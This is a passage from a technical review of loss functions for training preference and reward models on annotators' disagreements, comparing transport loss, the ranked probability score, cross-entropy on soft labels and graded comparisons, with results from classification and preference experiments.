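| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| 4 | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| 7 | 14% | 14% | 43% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% | 40% |

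Some entries are exactly right because the true share happens to be the median of the possible observed shares. With a single annotator, the model learns only the majority's choice, as it does with the sigmoid loss on pairwise votes.

Labelling more responses does not remove the bias. Under cross-entropy, the sampling errors of small groups average out over many similar responses, but under the transport loss, a thousand similar responses with three annotators each have the same median as before. Collecting more labels for each response does help. Bellemare and colleagues prove that the gradient of the sampled loss, which is used to adjust the model's predictions, approaches the correct gradient as the number of samples grows.

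Increasing the penalty for harm does not help either. If category 6 had a reward of −300 instead of −3, every entry in the last two columns of the first table would be larger by the same factor, and a prediction of 0% would still have the lowest average. The size of the penalty affects how strongly training pushes predictions towards the median, but not where the median is.

This can reverse the choice between two responses. Suppose 80% of people put one response in category 1 and 20% consider it useless and harmful and put it in category 6, while everyone puts another response in category 2. Their mean rewards are 0.2 and 0.5, so the second is better under the developer's rewards. With three annotators per response, the transport loss is lowest when the model predicts category 1 with certainty for the first response, because all three annotators choose that category 51.2% of the time. The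 predicted mean rewards are then 1 and 0.5, so best-of-two selection returns the first response.

Squaring the distances in the transport cost creates a different error. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a score that averages the squared distance between the observed value and values drawn from the forecast. It is related to the Wasserstein metric and is not proper, because the best strategy is to predict the mean with certainty. If half the annotators rate a response 1 out of 5 and half rate it 5, a model trained on single ratings with this loss would predict that everyone rates it 3.

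The bias is a greater concern for a developer with three to five real annotators than for Li and colleagues, who used a language model to estimate a whole distribution for each response. In a small test by Bellemare and colleagues, the outcomes were 0, 1 and 10, and the model had to give 1 and 10 the same probability. Training on the transport loss with one sample at a time put most of the probability on 0. This solution was further from the target than the cross-entropy solution, even when measured by the true transport distance.

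### The ranked probability score

The ranked probability score takes distance into account without this bias. It uses the same shares above each gap as the transport loss, but squares their differences:

ranked probability score = Σ w_k (P_k − Q_k)².

In the usual version for ordered categories, all the widths are 1. Using the gaps between rewards as widths gives the continuous ranked probability score, a standard measure for weather forecasts. Bellemare and colleagues call the corresponding distance between two distributions the Cramér distance.

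Suppose 60% of people choose the better of two categories and 40% the worse, the gap between them is 1, and one annotator labels each response. If the model predicts a share s for the better category, the average losses are

transport: 0.6(1 − s) + 0.4s = 0.6 − 0.2s

ranked probability score: 0.6(1 − s)² + 0.4s² = (s − 0.6)² + 0.24.

| Predicted share for the better category | Transport loss | Ranked probability score |
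|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 60% (true share) | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The transport loss keeps falling until the predicted minority share reaches zero, while the ranked probability score is lowest at the true share of 60%. Adding annotators per response shrinks the constant 0.24 but doesn't move that minimum. The two losses differ because the ranked probability score squares the distances. The average squared distance to a set of numbers is lowest at their mean, and the mean of the observed shares is the true share however small the groups are.

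The score also distinguishes between the two models in Li and colleagues' example. Measured against the target distribution, the model that predicted unhelpful verdicts scores 0.09² × 1.5, or 0.012, and the one that predicted harmful verdicts scores 0.09² × 3.5, or 0.028.

Another way to write the score shows what the transport loss leaves out. For a single label y, with X and X′ drawn independently from the predicted distribution, Gneiting and Raftery give a form that, as a loss, is

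average distance from X to y − ½ × average distance from X to X′.

The first term is the transport loss for a single label. It penalises any probability placed away from y, so on its own it discourages predictions with any spread. The second term is half of the predicted spread, which is exactly the amount to subtract to make the loss proper. In the 60/40 case the second term is s(1 − s), and subtracting it from 0.6 − 0.2s gives the formula for the ranked probability score above.

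Bellemare and colleagues compared the losses on a real prediction task, training a neural network to estimate a song's year of release, from 1922 to 2011, from 90 numerical features. Each song has one year, so the network had one sample per input. Training on the transport loss gave significantly worse results than training on either of the other two. The Cramér distance gave the lowest squared error and the lowest transport loss on test songs, while cross-entropy gave a slightly better likelihood. The test supports the mathematics, but a release year is a fact rather than a distribution of opinions, so the test doesn't show how well the losses capture disagreement between annotators.

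With the rewards chosen by Li and colleagues, the ranked probability score is proper but not strictly proper, because categories 3 and 4 share the reward −1. The distance between them is therefore zero, so neither this score nor the transport loss depends on how the model divides probability between them. Suppose everyone assigns category 4, helpful but harmful, to a working guide to breaking into cars. If a model is certain that the guide belongs in category 3, the correct category for a harmless refusal, both losses are zero, whereas cross-entropy is infinite.

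Waghmare and Ziegel state that any loss built from distances in this way is proper if the distances satisfy a condition called conditional negative definiteness, and strictly proper if they satisfy a stronger version of it. A developer could meet the stronger condition by placing the categories in a plane, with helpfulness on one axis and harm on the other, and using straight-line distance. If harm takes away 2 points, category 3 is at (−1, 0), category 4 is at (1, −2), and the distance between them is 2.83. The resulting loss, called the energy score, is strictly proper and would penalize confusing a refusal with harmful help.

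### Errors that cross-entropy punishes more

When a model cannot match the true distribution, it is not obvious which proper loss to use. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper losses can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with infinite data, and that the user has to choose a loss that suits the application.

The earlier target of 90% in category 1 and 10% in category 2 gives an example in favour of accounting for the distance between categories. Suppose one model predicts (0.9, 0.01, 0, 0, 0, 0.09) and another predicts (0.9, 0.005, 0.095, 0, 0, 0). Cross-entropy is lower for the first model, at 0.555 against 0.625, even though it wrongly predicts that 9% of people will find the response useless and harmful. The ranked probability score is lower for the second, at 0.014 against 0.028, which seems more sensible.

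For rare harms, cross-entropy can be the better choice. Suppose 10% of people would put a response in category 6 and the rest would put it in category 1. One model overestimates the share for category 6 at 20%, and another underestimates it at 1%.

| Predicted share for category 6 (true share 10%) | Cross-entropy | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.362 | 0.040 |
| 1% | 0.470 | 0.032 |

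The table gives the ranked probability score against the true distribution. This score is slightly lower for the careless model because it depends only on the size of the error, and that model is off by 9 points rather than 10. Cross-entropy is considerably higher for the careless model because it depends on ratios, and that model's 1% is a tenth of the true share, while the other model's 20% is only twice the true share. A developer who wants to know about minorities who see a danger would probably accept an overestimate of 20% more readily than an underestimate of 1%.

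More generally, squared error and cross-entropy differ in how they weight decision thresholds. Suppose a developer blocks a response when its predicted chance of harm exceeds some threshold, which depends on how bad it is to release a harmful response compared with blocking a good one. Mark Schervish showed, and Gneiting and Raftery restate, that essentially every proper loss for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted total of the penalties for wrong decisions over all possible thresholds. Squared error gives all thresholds the same weight. Cross-entropy gives a threshold t the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which is about five times as large at 5% as at 50%, and 25 times as large at 1%. Cross-entropy ignores how severe a category is, but puts most of its weight on decisions about rare or nearly certain events.

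The developer can also combine losses. Gneiting and Raftery point out that a sum of proper scores is proper, so cross-entropy plus the ranked probability score is strictly proper, takes account of the distance between categories, and can distinguish categories 3 and 4. Adding the transport loss to cross-entropy does not produce a proper loss. With a true 90/10 split between categories 1 and 6, three annotators per response and equal weights on the two losses, the prediction with the lowest expected loss gives category 6 a probability of 3.6% instead of 10%. Bellemare and colleagues report that two earlier research groups needed such a mixture to get good results from transport losses, and suspect that they needed it because of this bias.

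### Targeted label smoothing

Before training, Li and colleagues also change the labels to prevent overconfident predictions. When all the judgements fall into one category, they move a small part of the probability to another, for example changing (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) to (0.999, 0.001, 0, 0, 0, 0). The usual method, label smoothing, spreads a fixed amount of probability evenly over all the categories. Li and colleagues object that this labels some harmless responses as harmful.

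If everyone puts a response in category 1 and the smoothing amount is 0.1, even spreading gives each of the other five categories about 1.7%, so the three harmful categories receive 5% in total. The transport distance between the smoothed label and the original is 0.183. Targeted smoothing also moves 8.3% out of category 1 but puts all of it in category 2, so the distance is only 0.042. Li and colleagues prove that this distance is never greater for targeted smoothing than for even spreading.

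The proof assumes that the probability goes to the category with the lowest transport cost, while the description of the method refers to the next most likely category, which can differ. If everyone puts a response in category 3, "not helpful, harmless", the lowest transport cost is to category 4, "helpful, harmful". That cost is zero because the two categories have the same reward. Following the proof literally would therefore label a harmless response as partly harmful, which is the error the method was meant to avoid.

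Smoothed labels can also have a low transport distance from the observed labels but misrepresent the crowd. If three annotators all choose category 1, a tenth of the population may still consider the response harmful. Moving probability to category 2 allows for doubt about the response's helpfulness but not its safety. Spreading probability evenly across all categories does allow for doubt about safety, but the amount is arbitrary and is the same for a cake recipe as for medical advice. A model trained with a strictly proper loss learns the average distribution of the smoothed labels, so any error in the smoothing becomes part of its predictions.

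### Who chooses the costs

In the method of Li and colleagues, the developer decides how much worse one category is than another, with no input from annotators. Li and colleagues assigned the six rewards themselves. The appendix they cite for the derivation defines the categories but does not derive the numbers.

Small changes to these numbers have large effects. Li and colleagues also list separate scores for each quality: 1, 0.5 and −1 for the three levels of helpfulness, 0 for harmless and −3 for harmful. Adding these would give categories 4, 5 and 6 rewards of −2, −2.5 and −4. The combined rewards they use are each one point higher, as if the score for harmful were −2. Categories 3 and 4 have the same reward only because of this difference. With the listed scores, confusing them would give a loss of 1.

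The wording of the categories also affects the loss. Under Li and colleagues' definitions, incorrect information can make a response "not helpful" or "harmful". Two annotators who notice the same factual mistake may therefore choose categories 3 and 6, which are 2 points apart, even though they agree about the response.

Developers who have only ordered labels often penalise errors by the number of steps between categories. *D3O* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for image ratings, with a penalty proportional to the difference in rank between the true category and any category the model scores above it. This avoids inventing rewards, but it assumes that all steps are equally serious. On a scale of "helpful", "unhelpful" and "harmful", the step from unhelpful to harmful would count the same as the step from helpful to unhelpful. Dong and colleagues argue that fixed ordinal labels can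 be too rigid when they come from subjective judgements.

The people affected could instead judge how bad each kind of answer is, for example by estimating in a survey how many unhelpful answers would be as bad as one harmful answer. Their replies would differ too, and the developer would have to decide how to combine them.

Training with cross-entropy lets the developer postpone the decision, because the rewards are applied only after the model predicts a distribution. If the reward for category 6 later changes from −3 to −10, the mean reward of the response with a 90/10 split falls from 0.6 to −0.1, and the developer does not need to retrain the model.

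## Experiments comparing majority labels with vote shares

In theory, training with cross-entropy on vote shares teaches a model how people's votes split, unlike training on majority labels. Researchers test this on real data by changing only the labels and keeping the model and items the same. Most of these tests use classifiers, which sort images or texts into categories, so the results apply most directly to preference models that predict response categories. They are weaker evidence about Bradley–Terry models, which must express every vote share as a difference between two scores.

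### Origins in image and text classification

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a dataset that many later tests have used. It contains 511,400 judgements of 10,000 tiny photographs, about 51 for each. For each judgement, an annotator chose one of ten categories, such as cat, dog or truck. The researchers trained eight kinds of image network on either the crowd's label distribution or the single official label for each photograph.

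Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other photographs from the same source. On photographs chosen to be unlike the training set, such as zebras labelled as horses, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. Cross-entropy against the official labels improved much more, from 0.7 to 0.5 on the similar photographs and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the unusual ones. Soft labels therefore changed the networks' probabilities more than their first choices.

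Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Soft Loss Functions*, extended the comparison to two datasets with far fewer annotators, and used the crowd's majority label as a baseline. One task was tagging words in Twitter posts by part of speech, and the other, LabelMe, was sorting photographs of places. The table also gives the entropy correlation, which is the correlation between the entropy of the model's predictions and that of the labels. Entropy is higher when a distribution is more evenly divided, so a high correlation means that the model tends to be less certain where people disagree more.

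| Dataset | Annotations per item | Accuracy, majority / soft | Cross-entropy, majority / soft | Entropy correlation, majority / soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word tagging | 5 | 77.9% / 80.0% | 2.58 / 1.67 | 0.52 / 0.67 |
| LabelMe | 2.5 | 80.4% / 84.9% | 3.07 / 1.64 | 0.15 / 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10H | 51 | 65.7% / 66.6% | 2.63 / 1.11 | 0.13 / 0.22 |

For word tagging and LabelMe, Uma and colleagues computed the soft labels in this table by making each label's probability proportional to the exponential of its number of votes, instead of using vote shares. A label with no votes therefore still gets some probability. This helped because no annotator had chosen the correct label for 11% of the items. Plain vote shares gave accuracies of 79.0% on word tagging and 83.5% on LabelMe, still higher than with majority labels.

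The exponential formula would be risky for judgements of harm because it can nearly erase a minority verdict and its results depend heavily on the number of annotators. In the headache example, eight annotators called response A helpful and harmless, one called it unhelpful and one called it harmful. The formula turns these votes into 99.8%, 0.1% and 0.1%. Yet if only three annotators had judged the response and all had found it helpful and harmless, the formula would still assign 4.5% to "harmful".

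Peterson and colleagues did not train networks on the crowd's own majority labels, so some of the gain over the official labels might have come from the crowd correcting mistakes. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the effect of correcting labels from the effect of using soft labels. They asked 480 people to label handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and collected about six annotations per image. They then trained models on the original labels, the new majority labels or soft labels from the same annotations. The new majority label differed from the original for about 3% of images. The table shows percentage accuracy against the original labels on images whose annotators disagreed.

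| Network | Original labels | New majority | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 56.6 | 58.0 | 58.9 |
| Two hidden layers | 57.9 | 56.4 | 60.2 |
| LeNet, an early image network | 72.5 | 69.8 | 73.7 |

The soft labels beat the new majority labels by 0.9 to 3.9 points, so correcting mistakes cannot explain the whole gain. Pavlovic and colleagues consider the accuracy gain less important than better calibration on difficult images and more consistent results between training runs. Their annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit, so the soft labels combined disagreement between annotators with each annotator's doubt.

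### Recent tests on ambiguous items

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, chose datasets in which they expected disagreement to reflect real ambiguity. In ChaosNLI, annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In POPQUORN, they rated how polite a text is. CIFAR-10H-Hard contains 1,103 photographs that cover the full range of disagreement in CIFAR-10H. The researchers trained a small network on top of a fixed pretrained model, ten times for each kind of label.

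| Dataset | Annotators per item | Accuracy, majority / soft | Kullback–Leibler divergence, majority / soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 51.8% / 55.3% | 0.367 / 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 6.7 | 52.0% / 52.0% | 0.430 / 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H-Hard | 50 | 78.5% / 78.1% | 0.596 / 0.406 |

Accuracy improved significantly only on ChaosNLI, but the predictions moved closer to the annotators' distribution on all three datasets. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in divergence of 32%, but the reductions calculated from the table are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average 20%. The entropy correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.28 on ChaosNLI and from 0.35 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10H-Hard. Even with a hundred annotators per item, the model's uncertainty only weakly predicted where people disagreed.

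In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) compared soft labels with hard labels that carry the same information. Their sampling method draws one hard label for each photograph from that photograph's label distribution before each epoch (one pass through the training data). Their cycling method instead uses the actual votes, one per epoch, until it has used them all. They trained an image network for 200 epochs on four fifths of CIFAR-10H and tested it on the rest. They measured cross-entropy against the annotators' distribution.

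| Training label | Cross-entropy | Accuracy | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.728 | 85.7% | 0.29 |
| Soft label | 0.510 | 86.9% | 0.39 |
| Hard label sampled each epoch | 0.505 | 87.0% | 0.39 |
| Votes in turn | 0.494 | 87.1% | 0.40 |

The majority label was clearly worst, and the differences between the other three methods were not statistically significant. Peterson and colleagues had found the same in 2019. For their DenseNet network, cross-entropy against the human distributions was 0.32 after further training on soft labels and 0.31 after further training on sampled hard labels, compared with 0.59 for the original labels. A developer who keeps the individual votes therefore doesn't need a loss that accepts soft labels.

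In a further test, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh assigned each photograph another photograph's label distribution before sampling. Accuracy fell to 12%, near the 10% expected from guessing. The benefit therefore depends on labels that reflect how people divided on each item, not just on labels that are less certain overall.

### Why training can differ when the target is the same

On average, sampled votes and soft labels give the same cross-entropy, because the loss is affine in the label. But training consists of many small steps, and the individual steps differ. Let p be the label distribution of an item, q the model's prediction and e the vector that puts all the weight on one sampled label. The slope of the loss with respect to the classifier's raw outputs is q − p for the soft label and q − e for the sampled label. These have the same average, but Gheibi and Ghazizadeh show that their squared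 lengths differ:

average of |q − e|² = |q − p|² + 1 − Σ p_k².

The additional term, 1 − Σ p_k², is zero for a unanimous item, 0.42 for a 70/30 split and 0.5 for an even split between two categories. When the prediction matches the label distribution, a soft label no longer changes the model, but sampled labels still change it in varying directions, most strongly on the items people disagree on most.

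Such noise can lead training to a different solution, even though the average loss has the same minimum. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh measured the curvature of the loss around the parameters each method found. The largest curvature was 105 with sampled labels and 242 with soft labels. Researchers often associate flatter solutions with better predictions on new data, but the two methods predicted equally well when they had the full distributions.

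The methods differed more when the researchers kept only 5 to 50 votes per photograph. The table gives the average cross-entropy over five runs.

| Votes per photograph | Soft label | Sampled each epoch | Votes in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

Hard labels did better in every row. However, with only five runs, none of these differences remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the soft-label result is worse with 50 votes than with 25, which suggests considerable random variation. A plausible explanation for the gain is that the noise from sampling labels stops the network from fitting the errors of small groups of annotators too closely. But if all five annotators agree, every sampled label is the same, so sampling adds no noise and cannot restore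 a minority view that the annotators missed.

How often labels are resampled also affects the result. When the researchers drew a new label for each photograph every epoch, cross-entropy was 0.503. When they kept the same sampled label for 50 epochs, it rose to 0.669, most of the way to the majority-label result. A model that sees one person's vote repeatedly can memorise it. This is less of a danger for preference models trained for a single epoch, as in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*.

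### Hate-speech labels and the limits of accuracy

Soft labels do not always help. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled by three annotators as hate speech, offensive or normal. They trained the language model BERT on majority labels, on soft labels, and with a separate output for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts. They averaged the separate outputs to make predictions. They measured accuracy as agreement with the majority label on 1,892 test posts.

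| Measure | Majority labels | Soft labels | Separate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, posts split only between hateful and offensive | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Average confidence when wrong on those split posts | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

The one-point gain from soft labels on posts split between "hateful" and "offensive" was not significant. Separate outputs reduced accuracy on disputed posts but made the model less confident in its mistakes. Muhumuza and colleagues describe this lower confidence as better calibration, but a model that was less confident about everything would also score better on their measure, so the improvement does not establish that the predicted probabilities match the vote shares. Averaging the outputs may have removed minority judgements that individual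 outputs had learned.

Muhumuza and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on disputed posts to majority voting, which presents a contested judgement as a fact. Annotators also marked the words behind their decisions, and among pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, 58% had marked largely the same words. This is some evidence that the disagreement was real. But chance alone would produce part of the accuracy gap between unanimous and disputed posts. Suppose the public would split 60 to 40 between the two labels for a post, and three random annotators judge it. A perfect model chooses the label that 60% of people would choose. If the three annotators agree, the model matches their label 77% of the time. If they split two to one, it matches the majority only 60% of the time, a gap of 17 points that comes only from which annotators labelled the post.

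Accuracy against a majority label measures whether a model puts the most popular category first. On a 60/40 item, predictions of 51% and 99% for the popular category count as equally accurate, although 51% is much closer to the actual vote share. A model that learns the vote share exactly puts the same category first as one that learns only the majority's choice. With plenty of data, soft labels should therefore bring little or no gain in accuracy. Where accuracy did rise, it was probably because soft labels made it easier to learn from limited or noisy data.

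*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* suggests different measures when vote shares are available. For a model that only picks a winner, it suggests regret, which is the share of people who prefer the other response minus the share who would be in the minority anyway. On a 60/40 pair, picking the less popular response gives a regret of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. For a model that predicts probabilities, it suggests the squared difference between the predicted probability and the vote share.

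### Direct comparisons on preference data

Experiments on preference data give less clear results. Fang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on vote shares and on majority labels as baselines for their method. Across the eight combinations of dataset and model size whose RewardBench results appear above, the models trained on vote shares scored higher in five and those trained on majority labels in three. The differences ranged from 4.3 points in favour of vote shares to 13.9 points in favour of majority labels. RewardBench does not score how well a model predicts vote shares.

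Soft labels raised the entropy correlation in classification, but training on every judgement did not help Zhang and colleagues' Bradley–Terry models detect divided pairs. One reason may be that each item had few annotators, although soft labels helped with similar numbers in word tagging and LabelMe. The form of the model may also matter. A classifier can learn that a blurry photograph is ambiguous and spread its probability across several labels. To represent a divided pair, a Bradley–Terry model has to give the two responses similar scores, and those scores must also fit comparisons with many other kinds of response.

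### Estimated disagreement as a required lead

Most preference datasets have one judgement per pair, so there is no vote share to train on. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, estimated one by asking a language model, Llama-3 70B, to judge each pair ten times. They kept the original human choice as the label and used the ten answers to set how far the chosen response should lead. If k of the ten answers favour response A, the required lead is m = |k − 5|/5, and the loss becomes

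loss = log(1 + exp(m − (r_chosen − r_rejected))).

The required lead is 1 when all ten answers agree, 0.4 when they split 7 to 3, and 0 when they split evenly. If the chosen response's score leads by 1, the loss has a slope of 0.50 for a unanimous pair and 0.27 for an evenly split one, so training pushes the scores of unanimous pairs apart more strongly.

However, the loss is lowest when the model predicts more agreement than the real vote share, especially on pairs where most people already agree. If unlimited real votes would divide 90 to 10 and the required lead is 0.8, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.91, which corresponds to a vote share of 95%. For a 60/40 pair with a required lead of 0.2, it is lowest at 61%. Using the estimated share directly as a soft label would avoid this bias, although the estimate could still be wrong.

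To test the method, three annotators judged 150 pairs of responses, 25 from each of six datasets. They guessed how many of ten people would prefer each response, rather than voting for the one they preferred themselves. The table compares the average guess with the model's predicted share.

| Test pairs | Number | Correlation, baseline / required lead | Average error, baseline / required lead |
|---|---|---|---|
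| Several correct answers possible | 106 | 0.572 / 0.626 | 0.263 / 0.234 |
| One correct answer | 44 | 0.802 / 0.799 | 0.163 / 0.158 |
| PRISM | 25 | 0.472 / 0.658 | 0.275 / 0.205 |
| WebGPT | 25 | 0.677 / 0.637 | 0.171 / 0.159 |
| InstructGPT-J | 25 | 0.573 / 0.544 | 0.315 / 0.319 |
| UltraFeedback | 25 | 0.248 / 0.277 | 0.255 / 0.270 |

The gains were largest for prompts with several correct answers, as the researchers had hoped. But some datasets got worse on one or both measures, and correlations from 25 pairs are very imprecise. The baseline was a published model, whereas Padmakumar and colleagues trained their own version and tuned its learning rate. They did not compare it with a model trained in the same way but with no required lead, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the estimated disagreement. Ten answers from one language model may also reflect its own inconsistency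 more than differences between people.

### Several scoring functions for one crowd

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, by Daniel Halpern and colleagues, replaces the single score with an ensemble, a small set of scoring functions with weights that add up to 1. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score one response higher equals the share of people who prefer that response.

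A weighted mixture of scoring functions can represent crowds that a Bradley–Terry model cannot. In the earlier example with responses X, Y and Z, 60% of people prefer X to Y, 60% prefer X to Z, and 90% prefer Y to Z. The Bradley–Terry model predicted that only 46% prefer X to Y. Three scoring functions can match all the shares exactly: one with weight 0.6 that ranks X > Y > Z, one with weight 0.3 that ranks Y > Z > X, and one with weight 0.1 that ranks Z > Y > X.

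The match does not prove that the functions correspond to real groups of people. The same three vote shares would result if 50% of people ranked X, Y, Z, 30% ranked Y, Z, X, 10% ranked Y, X, Z and 10% ranked Z, X, Y. In this crowd, 30% of people put X last, compared with 40% in the first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise votes cannot reveal such facts about larger sets of responses, and recommend collecting full rankings or asking people to choose the best response from a longer list.

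Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard even for a single prompt, so the researchers build an approximate one step by step. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B. The researchers train the first function on the vote share with a squared-error loss, and it scores A higher. Its vote counts as 100% for A, which is 30 points too high. They train the next function on this remaining error, which pushes it towards B, and then choose new weights for all the functions. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would match the 70% share exactly for this pair, but the same weights have to work for all the training pairs.

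Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight functions, each based on Llama-3-8B, on four datasets.

| Dataset | Pairs | Source of votes | Average votes per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | People | 4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | People | 3.5 |
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries) | 3,217 | People | 7.6 |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | Preference models | 10 |

On new prompts from each dataset, two to four functions were enough to achieve a lower squared error than any single function that only picks winners could. The gains levelled off at around six functions. The functions also differed in how they ranked 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, with the smallest differences for the Reddit summaries.

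However, the comparison uses a weak baseline. On a 70/30 pair, a function that always picks A predicts 100% instead of 70%, so its squared error is 0.09. A single Bradley–Terry model with a margin of 0.85 predicts 70% and has no error. The published comparison leaves out the important baseline, which is a single model trained on vote shares with its output read as a probability. The results therefore show that a few functions can approximate vote shares better than one function that only picks a winner, but not that an ensemble is better calibrated than an ordinary preference model.

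An ensemble can also have a low average error while ignoring a small minority. If 10% of people object to every response that the other 90% favour, an ensemble that leaves them out has a squared error of 0.01. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove functions that disagree unusually often with the population with only a limited loss of calibration. They propose this as protection against extreme views, but it could also remove the function that best represents people who notice a danger.

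### Calibration against vote shares

"Calibration" also has a weaker meaning, which requires only that a model's prediction match the average vote share among the pairs that receive that prediction. Suppose a model predicts 80% for a set of pairs, half of them unanimous and half split 60 to 40. The average vote share for the preferred response is 80%, so the model counts as calibrated even though it gives contested and unanimous pairs the same prediction. Its squared error against the vote share is 0.04 on every pair. A developer who wants to detect disagreement should therefore measure the error on each pair before averaging.

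In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) define calibration for whole rankings and for parts of them, such as pairs. They prove that a model calibrated for full rankings is also calibrated for pairs, but that the reverse does not hold. When they applied their measures to preference models, calibration correlated strongly but not perfectly with accuracy on a benchmark, so choosing the most accurate model is a reasonable start but does not guarantee the best probabilities.

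Small groups of annotators also inflate the measured error. For a 70/30 pair with four votes, even a perfect prediction of 70% has an average squared error of 0.0525 against the observed share, because that share varies by chance. Halpern and colleagues prove that this noise adds the same constant to every ensemble's expected error, so it makes the best ensemble look less accurate than it is but doesn't change which one is best on average. If each pair has at least two independent votes, a researcher can estimate its noise by multiplying the two observed shares and dividing by one less than the number of votes. The researcher can then subtract the average noise across pairs from the measured error.

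## Experiments with graded comparisons

A developer needs several annotators per pair to measure a vote share, but a single annotator can give a graded comparison, reporting which response she prefers and how much better it is. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists two established ways to use the grade: as a margin that the preferred response must reach, or as a soft label. A third approach models how annotators choose a grade and learns the boundaries between grades from the data.

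### Required margins

Meta collected over a million comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models. In each one, an annotator chose a response and marked it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". *Llama 2* (2023) gives a loss of the same form as that of Padmakumar and colleagues, log(1 + exp(c − (r_chosen − r_rejected))), but the required margin c depends on the annotator's own grade. One set of values Meta tried was 3, 2, 1 and 0, from the strongest grade to the weakest.

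Training pushes hardest on the strongest preferences, but c is only a soft lower limit on A's lead over B. The loss keeps falling as the lead grows, whatever the grade, so nothing keeps that lead small when everyone finds A only slightly better.

Meta found that the required margin improved its helpfulness model, especially on pairs of clearly different responses. On the helpfulness test set, the final model agreed with the annotator on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% of the "better" pairs, 60.9% of the "slightly better" pairs and 54.7% of the rest. Annotators also agreed less with each other on similar responses, so part of this decline is probably due to the labels rather than the model.

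According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta later dropped the required margin because its benefit shrank as the data grew. Liu and colleagues add that Llama 3's developers merged the two strongest grades and discarded pairs with the other two. The grades then served only to filter the data.

### Target probabilities

A developer can instead turn each grade into a soft label q, such as 1 for "A much better", 0.75 for "A slightly better", 0.5 for a tie, 0.25 for "B slightly better" and 0 for "B much better". The loss is then the cross-entropy for soft labels, −q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m), where m is the margin. If every annotator finds A slightly better, the loss is now lowest at a finite margin of log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10.

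Liu and colleagues' theory requires unbiased labels, meaning that the average label for a pair equals the true vote share. They prove that such labels exist for any share and any set of grades that includes 0 and 1. For example, if 80% of people prefer A and the only grades are 0, 0.5 and 1, labelling the pair 1 ("A better") 60% of the time and 0.5 (a tie) 40% of the time gives the required average of 0.8.

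The result that finer labels never loosen the bound on error rests on the fact that a coarse label can be treated as a noisier version of a fine one. For example, replacing a label of 0.75 with a random vote that favours A three times in four keeps the average the same but adds noise.

The amount of noise that finer labels remove depends on how annotators use them. If 65% vote for A (1) and 35% for B (0), the votes have a mean of 0.65 and a variance of 0.2275. If annotators instead give labels of 0.5 and 0.8 equally often, the mean is still 0.65, but the variance is only 0.0225. If 65% answer "A much better" (1) and 35% "B much better" (0), the variance is 0.2275 again, so the finer labels remove no noise.

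In their main experiment, the researchers tested the favourable case. They took pairs from a public preference dataset and calculated an assumed true share for each pair from the scores of a 27-billion-parameter preference model. They then generated labels with two, three or five levels, always using the two levels closest to the true share. The table gives the percentage accuracy of models trained on these labels, averaged over five runs. The Llama model has 1 billion parameters and the Gemma model 2 billion.

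| Training labels | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact share | 93.8 | 81.9 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| Five levels | 93.7 | 81.0 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| Three levels | 93.6 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 85.8 |
| Two levels | 93.3 | 76.7 | 93.7 | 82.4 |

Finer labels made little difference on held-out pairs but helped on RewardBench. Most of the gain came from adding a tie option, which raised accuracy by about 3.5 points for both models. Going from three to five levels added 0.8 points for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma. The labels were simulated and unbiased by construction, so the experiment shows that less noisy labels help, but not that human grades are less noisy.

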